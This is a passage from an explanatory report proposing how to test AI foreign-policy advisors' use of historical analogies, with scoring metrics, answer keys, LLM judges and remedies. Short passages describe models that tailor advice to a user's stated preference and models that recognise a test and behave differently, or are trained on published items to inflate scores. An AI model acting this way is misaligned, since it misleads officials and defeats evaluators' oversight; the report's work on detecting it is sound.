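To test whether an analogy changes a model's advice, researchers could keep the crisis the same and vary only the historical case it is compared to. Suppose one country demands a fortified border district from its neighbour and promises peace in return. The model advises the neighbour's ally on whether to support or oppose the concession. Researchers could give the model five versions of this question. The percentages below are invented to show how to read the results.

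| Version | Sentence added to the scenario | Share of answers that oppose the concession |
|---|---|---|
| No case | None | 40% |
| Munich | In 1938 Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland, and Germany broke the agreement within six months. | 55% |
| July 1914 | In 1914 governments backed their allies and mobilised, and a dispute over Serbia became a general war. | 30% |
| Lesson only | Concessions to an aggressor lead to further demands. | 54% |
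| Preference only | The minister is inclined to oppose the concession. | 45% |

In this example, adding a sentence about Munich raises opposition by 15 percentage points compared with giving no historical case. Replacing Munich with July 1914 lowers opposition by 25 points. The crisis is the same each time, so the added sentence must cause the difference.

The last two versions help explain why. The lesson alone has almost the same effect as Munich, which would suggest that the model responds to the lesson and that the historical evidence adds little. The minister's preference alone has a smaller effect. This comparison matters because a user who mentions Munich usually opposes a concession, and a model that tends to agree with its user might respond to that hint and ignore the history. If the preference alone had also raised opposition to 55 percent, researchers could not attribute the change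 to Munich.

The researchers would need to run each version many times. Suppose a model opposes the concession in 40 percent of its answers to the same question. Two runs will then disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). Someone who asked once without Munich and once with it would often see the advice change, and could easily mistake random variation for an effect of the analogy. The researchers would also need many different crises, since an analogy might change the advice in one but not in another.

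In the nuclear benchmark, the researchers added sentences to the escalation scenarios saying that the threat endangered the country's survival and that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. Compared with the unchanged scenarios, these sentences raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The changes for the other five models were not statistically significant. The benchmark could test analogies if a past case replaced those sentences. The experiment on a possible island attack in 2028 instead keeps the past cases fixed and changes the names of the present-day countries.

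A finding that analogies make no difference would be hard to interpret. A model can use what it learned about Munich in training even when the question doesn't mention it. If a description of a fortified border district is enough to make the model draw on Munich, mentioning it will add little, and the analogy will seem to have no effect. Swapping in a different case helps, because the new case may counteract the one the model was already using. But if the swap makes no difference either, the model may not be using history at all, or it may rely so heavily on one case that another can't displace it.

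An invented case would give researchers more control. They could describe a past dispute between two fictional countries and give it two endings, one in which a concession kept the peace and one in which it led to war. The model could not have learned either ending in training, so any difference in its advice would come from the outcome of the dispute. But a fictional dispute lacks the fame and emotional force of Munich, so the effect might be smaller than in real use. Testing both real and invented cases would show how much of an analogy's influence depends on that fame.

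A model may be right to change its advice in response to an analogy. Thinking of 1914 helped Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis. A good adviser should respond to past cases that reveal a real danger and resist those that only look similar. To test whether a model does this, researchers would also have to include cases that fit the crisis badly and check whether they influence the advice less.

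## How to test an AI advisor's use of history

Swapping one past case for another can show whether an analogy changes a model's advice, but not whether the model would have raised the case unprompted, whether the case fits, or whether the model knew of a dispute about the case and left it out. A single test could cover all of these questions by combining methods that researchers have so far used separately. Nobody is known to have run such a test, so the steps below are a proposed design, and the results in the worked example are invented.

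Evaluators have few foreign-policy tests to copy. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened 79,954 records, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 papers that evaluate AI on statecraft or a close substitute. Seven of them use strategy games such as Diplomacy. Governments may have better tests that they keep secret.

AI advisors are hard to test partly because foreign-policy questions often have no agreed right answer. Pozniak and Sania recommend deciding in advance what testers can score directly, what experts must judge, and what the test should treat as unresolvable. Anyone can check whether a memo names Munich, but an expert must judge whether Munich fits the crisis. Nobody can settle whether a refusal in 1938 would have prevented the war, or what the best policy is in most invented crises. The test should therefore score how a memo uses history and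 leave its recommendation ungraded.

*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compares five tests of models' historical skills. Scores fell sharply when the tests moved from questions that models had probably seen in training to questions they had not seen, from Western to global history, and from multiple choice to open answers. These results suggest that the new test should use freshly written scenarios, include relevant cases from outside Europe and the United States, and require free-form memos.

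Hutchinson also concluded that historical reasoning was beyond the best models, but that conclusion has held up less well than the comparisons. A few months later, *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) reported near-perfect scores on the history paper of Poland's school-leaving exam. But the totals hid uneven skills. The ranking of models changed with the type of task and source, and models consistently did worse on Polish than on global history. Some answers took a source at face value when the exam required an analysis of it. Even on a school exam, which is easier than advising on a war, a single total was misleading, so the new test should report its scores separately.

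### Writing the scenarios

Testers write 40 short crisis scenarios. Some should resemble Munich in their causes, others July 1914 or a less famous case, and a few should have no close parallel. Before testing begins, historians and regional specialists record which past cases would be defensible analogies for each scenario and which differences would matter. Without that record, testers couldn't tell whether a model cites Munich often because it overuses the analogy or because many of the scenarios resemble Munich.

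For the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, Jensen and colleagues had one expert write each scenario, another review it and a third person check it. Specialists in testing AI looked for wording that might push a model towards one option, and military officers reviewed a subset. A test about history also needs a check for wording that accidentally suggests a particular precedent. For example, Kennedy called the blockade of Cuba a "quarantine", so that word alone could lead a model to draw on the 1962 crisis.

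The main scenarios should use invented countries. A recognisable setting would put a historical cue into every version, so testers could not see what a model does without one. Payne defends a recognisable Cold War setting because it lets models draw on relevant knowledge, and argues that wholly unfamiliar states would test something less useful for policy. This is a fair argument for realism, and a smaller set of scenarios with real countries could show whether the results carry over.

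Take the demand for a fortified border district again. Testers would write seven texts of this scenario:

| Version | What testers add | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | Nothing | Which case the model raises unprompted |
| Irrelevant cue (two texts) | The two sides held talks in Munich, or in Hanover | Whether surface features affect the case or the advice |
| Supplied analogy (two texts) | A briefing compares the demand to Munich, or to July 1914 | Whether the case changes the advice |
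| Stated preference (two texts) | The minister is inclined to accept the demand, or to refuse it | Whether the model picks a case to suit the user |

The irrelevant-cue test adapts Gilovich's experiment with boxcars and boats. Setting the talks in Munich should not make a model more likely to cite the 1938 agreement or to advise refusal.

The test includes the preference versions because models tend to adjust to their users. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user's belief was revealed.

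The tester gives the model each text ten times, each time in a new conversation, because Cocu and colleagues found that answers to disputed historical questions vary a great deal between identical runs. With seven texts for each of 40 scenarios, this produces 2,800 memos per model.

### The memo and the follow-up question

The model has to give an assessment and one main recommendation in about 600 words, which leaves room to mention a dispute. The prompt doesn't mention history, so that any parallel comes from the model.

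Testers then ask about the memo's historical case in a new conversation, so that the model's answers aren't a defense of the memo. For Munich, they might ask what historians say about why Britain conceded and what would likely have happened if it had refused. They should avoid asking "Do historians disagree?", because that question invites a yes.

Comparing the two answers shows why a dispute is missing from the memo. If the model describes the dispute when asked about the case, it had the information and left it out. If it gives only the popular lesson both times, it probably lacks the information or can't recall it without more help.

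A memo can reasonably leave out a dispute about a historical case if its advice doesn't rely on that case. For example, when a memo mentions Munich in passing but bases its advice on the number of troops at the border, an account of Chamberlain's critics would only distract the reader. Testers should therefore count omissions only in memos that rely on the case. A coder can identify these memos by crossing out the historical passage and checking whether the recommendation has lost one of its stated reasons. This check covers only the memo's stated argument, so testers need the swapped versions to find out what affects the recommendation.

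Some follow-up questions also need to cover settled facts, in the same wording, as controls to catch a model that calls everything disputed. For example, a tester could ask what historians say about whether Kennedy secretly offered to remove the Jupiter missiles, and the model should answer that he did.

### The scores

Most of the scores correspond to one of the failures found in research on policymakers.

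| Score | How to calculate it | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Naming rate | Memos that name a past case ÷ all memos | How often the model uses history at all |
| Concentration | The sum of the squared shares of each case named | First case to mind |
| Second case | Memos that discuss more than one case ÷ memos that name a case | Single case |
| Disclosure rate | Memos that report the relevant dispute ÷ memos that rely on a disputed case | Popular lesson taken as fact |
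| Coverage | Positions in the answer key that the answer gives ÷ positions in the key | Missing scholarly views |
| Validity | Distinct positions in the answer that match the key ÷ distinct positions in the answer | Padding |
| Differences | Important differences that the memo states and addresses ÷ important differences in the key | Ignored differences |
| False disputes | Control answers that present a settled fact as open ÷ all control answers | False balance |
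| Cue effect | Share of memos naming Munich when talks are in Munich − share when they are in Hanover | Surface match |
| Preference effect | Share naming a given case when the minister wants to refuse − share when the minister wants to accept | Case chosen to suit a conclusion |
| Swap effect | Share recommending an action with one case − share with the other | Whether the analogy changes the advice |

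Coverage and validity come from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of methods for making models represent the range of human views. Like recall and precision, they should be used together, because a model can raise its coverage by listing every view it can generate, including views that nobody holds. Suppose the key for Munich has four positions and an answer lists five, but two of the five are the same position in different words and another has no support among historians. That leaves four distinct positions, three of which are in the key. Coverage is three quarters because the answer includes three of the key's four positions, and validity is also three quarters because three of the answer's four distinct positions are in the key.

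These two scores suit the follow-up answer better than the memo. An official choosing a policy needs only the disagreement that could change the decision, not all four positions on Chamberlain. A memo should therefore earn credit for disclosure only if it describes the dispute its advice depends on.

A difference should count only if the memo explains why it matters or why the comparison holds despite it. A reasoned explanation should earn credit even if the coder disagrees with its conclusion.

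Testers calculate the swap effect for each scenario and average the results. This average can hide large effects if, for example, Munich makes refusal more likely in half the scenarios and less likely in the rest. Averaging the size of each change, regardless of direction, avoids this but also counts chance differences as effects. If a model recommends refusal 40 percent of the time, two sets of ten runs of the same text will differ by about 17 percentage points on average. Testers should therefore run one text twice as often, split the results into two sets, and check whether swapping the case produces a larger difference than the one between those sets.

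### A worked example

Suppose a model writes 400 memos for the version with no cue, ten for each of the 40 scenarios. In this invented example 240 of them name a past case, so the naming rate is 60 percent. Each of the 240 uses one main case:

| Case | Memos | Share | Contribution to concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich 1938 | 96 | 40% | 0.160 |
| Cuba 1962 | 72 | 30% | 0.090 |
| July 1914 | 36 | 15% | 0.0225 |
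| Six other cases | 6 each | 2.5% each | 0.00375 in total |
| All cases | 240 | 100% | 0.276 |

A model that used *n* cases equally often would have a concentration of 1/*n*. This model's concentration of 0.276 is therefore equivalent to using about 3.6 cases equally often (1/0.276). It used nine cases in total, but three of them account for 85 percent of the memos.

The total can't show whether the model was choosing badly, even though the range looks narrow. Model A might name Munich in all six relevant memos for each of 16 scenarios, and do the same with Cuba for 12 scenarios, July 1914 for 6, and each of the other cases for one. Model B might draw from the same overall mix of cases regardless of the scenario. Both would have a concentration of 0.276, although only Model A's choice of analogy depends on the crisis.

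Testers can tell them apart by measuring concentration within each scenario. With so few memos per scenario, the best measure is the share of memo pairs that name the same case. Model A would score 1 and Model B about 0.28. Model A could still be wrong every time, so testers would also have to compare its choices with the cases the experts listed as defensible.

Of the 240 memos, 204 rely on Munich, Cuba or July 1914. This example assumes historians have written a key for each of these cases. If 48 of those 204 memos report the relevant dispute, the disclosure rate is 23.5 percent. If the model describes the dispute in 95 percent of its follow-up answers about the same cases, it can describe most of the disputes its memos leave out. If the follow-up figure were 25 percent, a lack of knowledge would better explain the omissions.

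The disclosure rate is less precise than it appears because memos about the same scenario tend to be alike. Model A's 204 memos come from 34 scenarios. If the memos were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 18 to 29 percent. But the 48 disclosures might all come from eight scenarios, with a disclosure in all six memos for each. Testers would then in effect have 34 observations, and the interval would run from about 9 to 38 percent, so a rival model that scored 35 percent might be no better.

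Adding new scenarios would help far more than rerunning the same ones. Jensen and colleagues therefore treat the scenario as the unit of analysis. They calculate a rate for each scenario and give every scenario equal weight in the average. They estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, redrawing the set of scenarios at random 10,000 times to see how much the average changes.

Even a precise rate of 23.5 percent would not show that the advice was bad, or that a human adviser would have done better. Pozniak and Sania recommend comparing people working alone, models working alone and people working with models. For this test, former officials could write memos on some of the same scenarios, and coders could score the memos without knowing who or what wrote each one.

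### Who writes the answer key

The key for each case lists the main positions and the settled facts. Deciding what counts as one position takes judgement. *Benchmarking and the Construction of Entities in the Humanities* (2026), an editorial introducing a collection of papers, argues that benchmarking in the humanities increasingly begins with this kind of decision, before any measurement.

Whether an answer key merges or splits similar positions can change a score substantially. Churchill thought the Second World War was easily avoidable, and Parker thought Chamberlain had refused better options. A key could list these as separate positions, along with the views that Chamberlain had few options and that he was buying time. An answer that gives Churchill's view and the "few options" view would cover half of those four positions, but two thirds if the key merged Churchill's view with Parker's.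 Testers should publish their list of positions and report whether their conclusions hold when positions are reasonably merged or split.

For many contested questions, researchers survey the public to find the range of positions. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,209 people, chosen to be representative of the United States, to measure how much of the range of opinion eight models covered on 60 questions. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 means complete coverage. For Munich, the positions have to come from people who know the scholarship, because a public survey would mostly collect the popular lesson that the test is meant to check.

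A high score on a general benchmark can't replace a test of how a model uses history. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, contains 16 questions on history and more than 1,200 on mathematics, according to Dan Cohen's newsletter Humane Ingenuity. Cohen, who has a doctorate in history, got only one answer right. Sixteen questions can't show much about a model's grasp of history, let alone its judgement of what historians dispute.

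Historians also have national and political leanings. Herring, Moyar, Summers and Sorley disagree fiercely about Vietnam, but all four are American and argue mainly about American choices. A Vietnamese historian might find the central questions missing from a key based on their work. Historians in Belgrade and Vienna would probably write different keys for July 1914. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their institutional and national vantage point may have affected which nuclear scenarios they wrote. Ortu and colleagues warn that their accounts of disputed events draw mostly on English-language or Western scholarship.

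Testers have little earlier work to copy. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found none that met their criteria for measuring coverage of viewpoints against separate references for different countries or social groups. They suggest asking several groups to propose positions, then recording which positions each group considers relevant or defensible. For the Cuban missile crisis, testers could recruit panels of historians of the United States, Russia and Cuba, have each panel write its list independently, and let every panel comment on the others' lists. A model might cover 80 percent of the American list and 40 percent of the Cuban one, and these separate scores would be more informative than an average of 60 percent.

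Even if the panels come from several countries, one might submit a distortion as a scholarly view, because some governments punish historians who contradict the official account. Each position should therefore come with published evidence and a reply to the main objections. If the panels still disagree about whether a view belongs, testers should record the disagreement in the key and calculate the scores with and without that view.

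Answer keys also contain plain mistakes. Liu and colleagues examined 50 cases in which their AI method for detecting conflicting evidence disagreed with the answer key. The key was wrong in 28 of them, usually because someone had mislabelled the example or the answer had gone out of date. Checking only disagreements misses any mistakes that the model and the key share, so historians should also recheck a random sample of agreements.

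### Human coders and AI judges

Someone has to read each memo and decide whether it relies on a case, reports a dispute or recommends force. People often disagree about such judgements. Ortu and colleagues asked five people whether each of 30 texts was closer to an accurate account of an event or to a distorted one. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Classifying recommendations is no easier. When models in the nuclear benchmark proposed something other than the listed options, two experts independently matched each of the 40 proposals to the nearest option. At least one expert chose the model's usual answer in 28 cases, but both did in only 20. If coders often disagree about whether a memo recommends a threat or a concession, a small swap effect means little. Coders should practise on sample memos first, and those who classify recommendations should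 not know which version of the scenario produced each one.

Testers should report both raw agreement and agreement corrected for chance, because the corrected figure can fall sharply when nearly every item gets the same label. In one part of the nuclear benchmark, DeepSeek's five runs agreed on practically every prompt, yet their corrected agreement was zero. The same could easily happen when scoring whether memos disclose a dispute, if only a few do.

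Coding 2,800 memos per model by hand would be slow and expensive, so testers would probably use another language model to judge most of them. The choice of judge can change the result. When Ortu and colleagues made neutral requests, one AI judge marked 8 percent of GPT-4.1 Mini's texts as not closer to the factual account, and another marked 28 percent, though all three judges ranked the same model best and the same model worst. But when the researchers asked for the distorted version, two judges rated GPT-4.1 Mini and Grok 3 Mini the most accurate of the five models, and the third rated them the least accurate.

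Ortu and colleagues still consider the judges at least as consistent as people, because the judges' majority verdict agreed with the human majority at 0.72, while people agreed with one another at 0.56. That comparison favours the judges, because a majority vote cancels out many individual errors and so will usually agree with another majority more closely than two individuals agree with each other. A fairer test would compare how closely one judge and one person each agree with the majority of the remaining people.

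A judge can also penalise the behaviour that testers want. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used a benchmark that scores how well an answer represents groups with different opinions. The scoring often favoured answers that took one side over those that set out several, so the researchers changed the judge's instructions. A judge with the same tendency might rate a memo that argues only for Parker as a better representation of Parker's view than one that also includes Charmley's reply. Testers should give the judge narrow questions, such as "Does the memo say that historians disagree about the effect of a refusal?", and require it to quote the sentence that answers each one.

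If people label some of the same memos, testers can correct for a judge's known errors. Suppose the judge detects 90 percent of real disclosures and wrongly reports one in 10 percent of memos that have none. The correction is:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If this judge had identified the 48 disclosures in the worked example, the corrected rate would be (0.235 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or about 17 percent instead of 23.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for correcting this kind of bias and calculating confidence intervals. According to the paper, an accurate judge with such a correction can give more precise estimates than human labels alone.

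The correction depends on the quality of the human-labelled sample. The corrected disclosure rate would be 22 percent if the true false-alarm rate were 5 percent, but 11 percent if it were 15 percent. A sample of a hundred memos is too small to distinguish reliably between these false-alarm rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections become unstable when the labelled sample is small, and that the paper's checks can reveal a poor judge but cannot fully repair the results. The sample should include all the main cases, because a judge that recognises disputes about Munich may miss those about a less familiar war. Wu and Bodhwani make a similar point about viewpoints unfamiliar to the judge.

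### Models that have seen the test or recognise it

Once testers publish the scenarios and keys, developers may train on them, either deliberately or because the pages end up in web text used for training. A model might, for example, learn to add that historians disagree whenever it mentions Munich. Its disclosure rate would then rise even if it were no better at judging which disputes matter. Control questions about settled facts would expose a model that adds the same disclaimer there, and requiring the model to report the relevant dispute would expose vague disclaimers. Neither check would detect a model that had memorised the right sentence for each case in the key.

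Keeping everything secret would prevent this but also stop outside historians from finding mistakes. Ortu and colleagues released all their paired accounts so people could inspect and contest them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the keys and a few sample scenarios, keep the rest private, and write new ones regularly. Pozniak and Sania suggest expert panels or secure test environments for sensitive evaluations. If a model does much better on the published scenarios than on private ones of similar difficulty, it was probably trained on the published ones.

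A model may also recognise a test without having seen the questions before. Invented countries and a tidy request for a memo are strong hints, and some models write in their reasoning that a situation looks artificial. A model that suspects a test might be more careful, so its disclosure rate could be higher than in real use. It could also be bolder if it decides that nothing is at stake.

To check for this, testers can place the same crisis in a realistic file of cables, maps and emails and see whether the scores change. They can also compare memos whose reasoning mentions a test with memos whose reasoning doesn't, although a model may recognise a test without writing that down. A government could also have cleared historians score memos that its staff had already requested for their work. Those scores could show how often a model names cases and reports disputes in practice, but not whether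 the cases changed the advice, because the memos would have no matched versions.

An AI advisor in a ministry also has its own instructions, documents and search tools. Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system may behave differently from the plain model and needs its own evaluation. A supplier's test of the plain model would not be enough, and officials would need to test the whole system again when the supplier updates the model or the ministry changes the instructions.

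## What makes the advice better, and at what cost

A ministry whose AI advisor cites Munich in every dispute can change the advisor's instructions, give it better sources, or change how people use its answers. *Thinking in Time* (1986), by Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the American presidency, and the historian Ernest May, offers an older remedy, a set of procedures for using history in government. According to the New York Review of Books, the legislators, ambassadors and military officers the two had taught at Harvard knew little history but constantly used it to support decisions they already favoured.

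### Neustadt and May's procedures

Government officials tend to start by discussing what to do. Neustadt and May wanted them to first establish what was happening and how it began. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes their methods, four of which directly concern analogies.

Officials start by sorting what they believe about the situation into what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed, which can expose gaps. On October 16, 1962, the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy said the Soviet move was as if the United States had suddenly put missiles in Turkey, which would be dangerous, and Bundy had to tell him that the United States had done so.

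When someone proposes an analogy, officials list how it resembles the present and how it differs. If they couldn't find at least three of each, May advised further discussion. The New York Review of Books explains how this might have helped Truman in Korea. The aggressions of the 1930s were a reason to drive the invaders out and restore the border, but they did not support his later decision to conquer North Korea, which brought China into the war.

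A long list of differences proves little, however, because an adviser can choose the right war and still pick the year that suits the argument. In his 1965 memorandum, Bundy listed many differences between France's war in Vietnam and America's, but he compared America with the France of 1954, which was close to defeat and had half a million troops in the war. The France of 1950 or 1951 would have looked much more like the United States of 1965. Bundy also didn't ask whether America might resemble the France of 1954 after three more years of fighting.

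Tracing the issue's history means drawing up a timeline, starting as early as possible, and asking who did what, when and why. In 1979 Jimmy Carter's administration learned that Soviet troops were in Cuba. Senator Frank Church demanded their withdrawal, and officials treated the troops as a new Soviet challenge. The unit had almost certainly been there since 1962, but nobody had asked when it arrived. The dispute took up months in which the Senate might have approved the SALT II arms treaty, which Carter withdrew after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

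Finally, officials ask what new fact would change their minds. Neustadt and May called this Alexander's question, after Russell Alexander, a public health expert who asked it in 1976 when the government was considering mass vaccination against swine flu. They also suggested asking advisers what odds they would give on the outcome they expect.

The support for these procedures is a set of case histories that Neustadt and May selected. Their main success story is the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy's advisers dropped comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade. The advisers argued at length over whether a surprise air strike would be another Pearl Harbor, and that comparison helped persuade Kennedy against a strike. The case suggests that examining analogies can help, but it happened 24 years before the book appeared, so it doesn't show whether a checklist will make people examine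 them.

### Instructions for a model

The procedures can be turned into a prompt. This proposed version adds a few requirements to address failures found in people and models. It has not been tested.

1. Before naming any past event, list what is known, unclear and presumed about the crisis.
2. Give a dated history of the dispute, including earlier demands and offers.
3. Propose past cases in which similar policies ended differently, and state whose position our government would occupy in each. If no case fits, write that.
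4. For each case, give the likenesses and differences that could affect the outcome, and explain what each one means for the advice.
5. Report any scholarly dispute that the advice depends on, and state settled facts plainly.
6. Only then choose a policy, and name the fact that would reverse the choice. Put the recommendation at the top of the finished memo.

The question about positions comes from the Gulf War experiments, in which students who all compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler disagreed about which country the United States resembled. Letting the advisor report that no case fits may reduce the pressure to produce one.

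### A blockade, before and after

Suppose Varda, a regional power, has declared a naval blockade of the island republic of Selm. Varda demands that Orland, Selm's ally, remove the conventional missiles it has stationed there. Varda's warships have turned back four fuel tankers without firing, and Selm has fuel for five weeks. In June, Orland refused Varda's offer to discuss the missiles. Orland's foreign minister now asks an AI advisor whether the navy should escort the next tankers.

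The countries and both memos are invented for illustration. Without the instructions, the model might write:

> Orland should escort the tankers. The closest precedent is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy stood firm and the Soviet Union backed down. Varda is testing Orland's resolve in the same way and will probably give way when it meets warships. Hesitation would invite further blockades.

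With the instructions, it might write:

> I recommend that Orland not send escorts yet, but fly in medical supplies and emergency fuel, keep an escort force ready outside the blockade, and privately offer to discuss the missiles. It should decide on escorts within two weeks, because Selm has only five weeks of fuel. We know that Varda has turned back four tankers without firing, and that it offered talks in June, before starting the blockade. We don't know whether its captains have orders to fire on warships, or how much fuel aircraft could deliver. We are presuming that Varda wants only the removal of the missiles. The Cuban crisis of 1962 also involved an island, an ally's missiles and a blockade, but Orland is in the Soviet Union's position, not Kennedy's. Kennedy let food and fuel through, while Varda is stopping fuel, so delay hurts Selm. These missiles are also conventional, which lowers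 the risk of nuclear war. Kennedy secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey, but historians disagree about how much that influenced Khrushchev, so Cuba is uncertain support for making a private offer now. In 1948–49, the Soviet Union closed the land routes to West Berlin, and reopened them after the United States and Britain had supplied the city by air for nearly eleven months. But the aircraft used corridors that the Soviet Union had accepted in 1945, and Selm has no such agreement. Reliable evidence that Varda's captains have orders to let warships pass would favour sending escorts now, as would signs that Varda is preparing to land troops.

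The question about positions makes the biggest difference. In 1962 the government that ran the blockade stood firm, so the popular lesson of Cuba applies to Varda. The Soviet Union, which was in Orland's position, turned back its ships carrying weapons. The Berlin blockade is a better guide for a government whose ally is under blockade, though it was of little use to Kennedy.

The longer memo could still be wrong, because aircraft may be unable to deliver enough fuel and an escort might have ended the blockade in a day. But the memo identifies what the minister needs to find out, starting with the captains' orders, though it takes several times as long to read.

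### Two changes that reduced escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether simple changes could make a model less aggressive. They reused the wargame by Rivera and colleagues, in which one model plays eight countries for 14 days. Each action has an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They used only the version that starts without a conflict and ran it ten times for each change. They tested Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training that they expected to be hard to restrain.

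One change lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The other added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. One addition summarised research on escalation, another told the model to write private thoughts about balancing its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions, and a third asked for its thoughts on de-escalation.

| Version | Average escalation score per country | Change from baseline |
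|---|---|---|
| Baseline, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of research | About 5.9 | −8% |
| Reflection on risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The lowest temperature and the de-escalation prompt each cut violent actions by more than 80 percent. Countries still escalated during the game, but much less. On the last day, the average score was 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt, compared with 11.1 in the baseline.

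These effects are large for such small changes, though they come from one weak model. They also don't show better judgement, because the game did not measure whether countries achieved their objectives, and prompting for de-escalation will tend to produce it whether or not it is wise. Elbaum and Panter note that escalation is sometimes desirable and that the aim should be advice that suits the user's needs.

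They also did not measure the use of history, and a lower temperature could even make it worse. At a low temperature, a model picks its most probable words more often. If Munich is the case it is most likely to name, it will probably name Munich even more often. Its answers would also vary less, and an official could mistake that consistency for good evidence.

### Instructions, sources, advocates and human judges

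Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, but they may not be enough. Models told to reconsider their choice of historical parallel rarely rejected the parallels they had proposed, and brief requests for balance barely changed reports on controversial topics. A model can also list three similarities and three differences between almost any two events, whether or not those points matter.

Small details in a prompt can also unintentionally change the advice. Officials are sometimes told to add context, such as the name of the minister they are briefing. According to AlgorithmWatch, changing such a detail sometimes reversed the policy position that a chatbot presented as based on the best available evidence. Jensen and colleagues cite work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, altered models' decisions. Staff should therefore leave out the minister's name and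 preferences, and run the prompt more than once.

Retrieval goes further by searching a chosen collection of documents and giving the model relevant passages along with the question. This should help most with lesser-known wars, where the model may never have learned the scholarly account, and less when the model ignores a conflict between documents it has just read. Elbaum and Panter recommend retrieval as a next step but did not test it. They did test a summary of research, which reduced escalation much less than the prompts that asked for reflection, but the summary was only 50 words of general advice, so this result is weak evidence about retrieval.

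If the software searches for "Munich" after the model has chosen Munich as the analogy, it will find better scholarship on a case that may not fit the crisis. A search for features of the crisis, such as a blockade that cuts off fuel, could turn up other cases. Someone also has to choose which sources to search and keep the collection up to date, and a narrow selection will leave out some disputes.

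Several models that answer the same question may share the same mistakes, so it would be better to assign them different cases. In the blockade crisis, one model could argue from Cuba and another from Berlin, and each could challenge the other's comparison. The Strategist reports Neustadt and May's view that considering a wider range of analogies is often more productive than fixating on one. However, a model assigned a case may argue from it however badly it fits, and two polished memos can make a weak analogy look like a serious argument. At least one model should therefore be free to argue that neither case helps. Even good opposing arguments may not change a decision, as Johnson's rejection of Ball's advice shows.

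The remaining option is for the model to propose cases and for people to judge whether they fit. The *Strategy Science* study offers modest support for this, since models given a hint missed few useful analogies, but most made more false matches than the students did. The judges should know the region and the present crisis, not just the past one. Writing down their own cases before seeing the model's would also help, since a list that begins with Cuba may lead them to think of other missile crises.

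For an urgent question, a ministry could use the instructions and have one specialist check the main comparison. Retrieval collections and panels of historians take too long to assemble during a crisis, so officials would have to prepare them in advance.

### How officials and soldiers weigh AI advice

All these remedies assume that the reader will treat the advice sensibly. People may follow a machine's wrong advice, which researchers call automation bias, or reject its good advice, which they call algorithm aversion. The experiments on military personnel mostly concern decisions about targets rather than strategy.

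*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a military targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap was largest when many civilians might be harmed, and it closed when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias.

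Closing the gap made people treat the AI and the officers alike, which is an improvement only if the AI deserves as much trust. The result also implies that a detailed account of Munich might make a reader more willing to accept a recommendation even if the historical comparison is bad.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) directly measured how people responded to right and wrong advice. They showed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, pictures of aircraft and asked whether each was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries.

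In the easier trials, cadets over-relied on AI advice less often than the public did. When given AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer because of it 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimates were about 8 and 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and experience with AI.

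Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include cadets who were already right and kept their answer. The paper counts advice as followed only if someone switched to match it, and the 516 cadet trials roughly equal the total number of easier trials with an AI adviser.

The cadets could check the AI's advice by comparing the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. An official can't check a claim about what would have happened in 1938 that way, so over-reliance could be more common with historical advice. But officials usually have colleagues to consult and more than ten seconds to decide.

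Evidence on strategic advice is thinner. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted AI more for strategic decisions when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, and operated under some human control and international oversight. The survey measured stated trust, not whether officers would follow a bad memo. In a Taiwan crisis exercise described by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), experts who were offered a hypothetical AI assistant immediately wanted to know the reasons for its recommendations and to compare its advice with that of the human experts at the table.

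In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 participants AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The model favoured considerations that supported participants' initial leanings, yet on average its advice moved them away from those leanings. Most experts surveyed had predicted otherwise. The participants were not officials deciding on war, but the result is a reason not to assume that ministers who hear mostly arguments for what they already think will become more extreme.

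### Objections to disclosing disagreement

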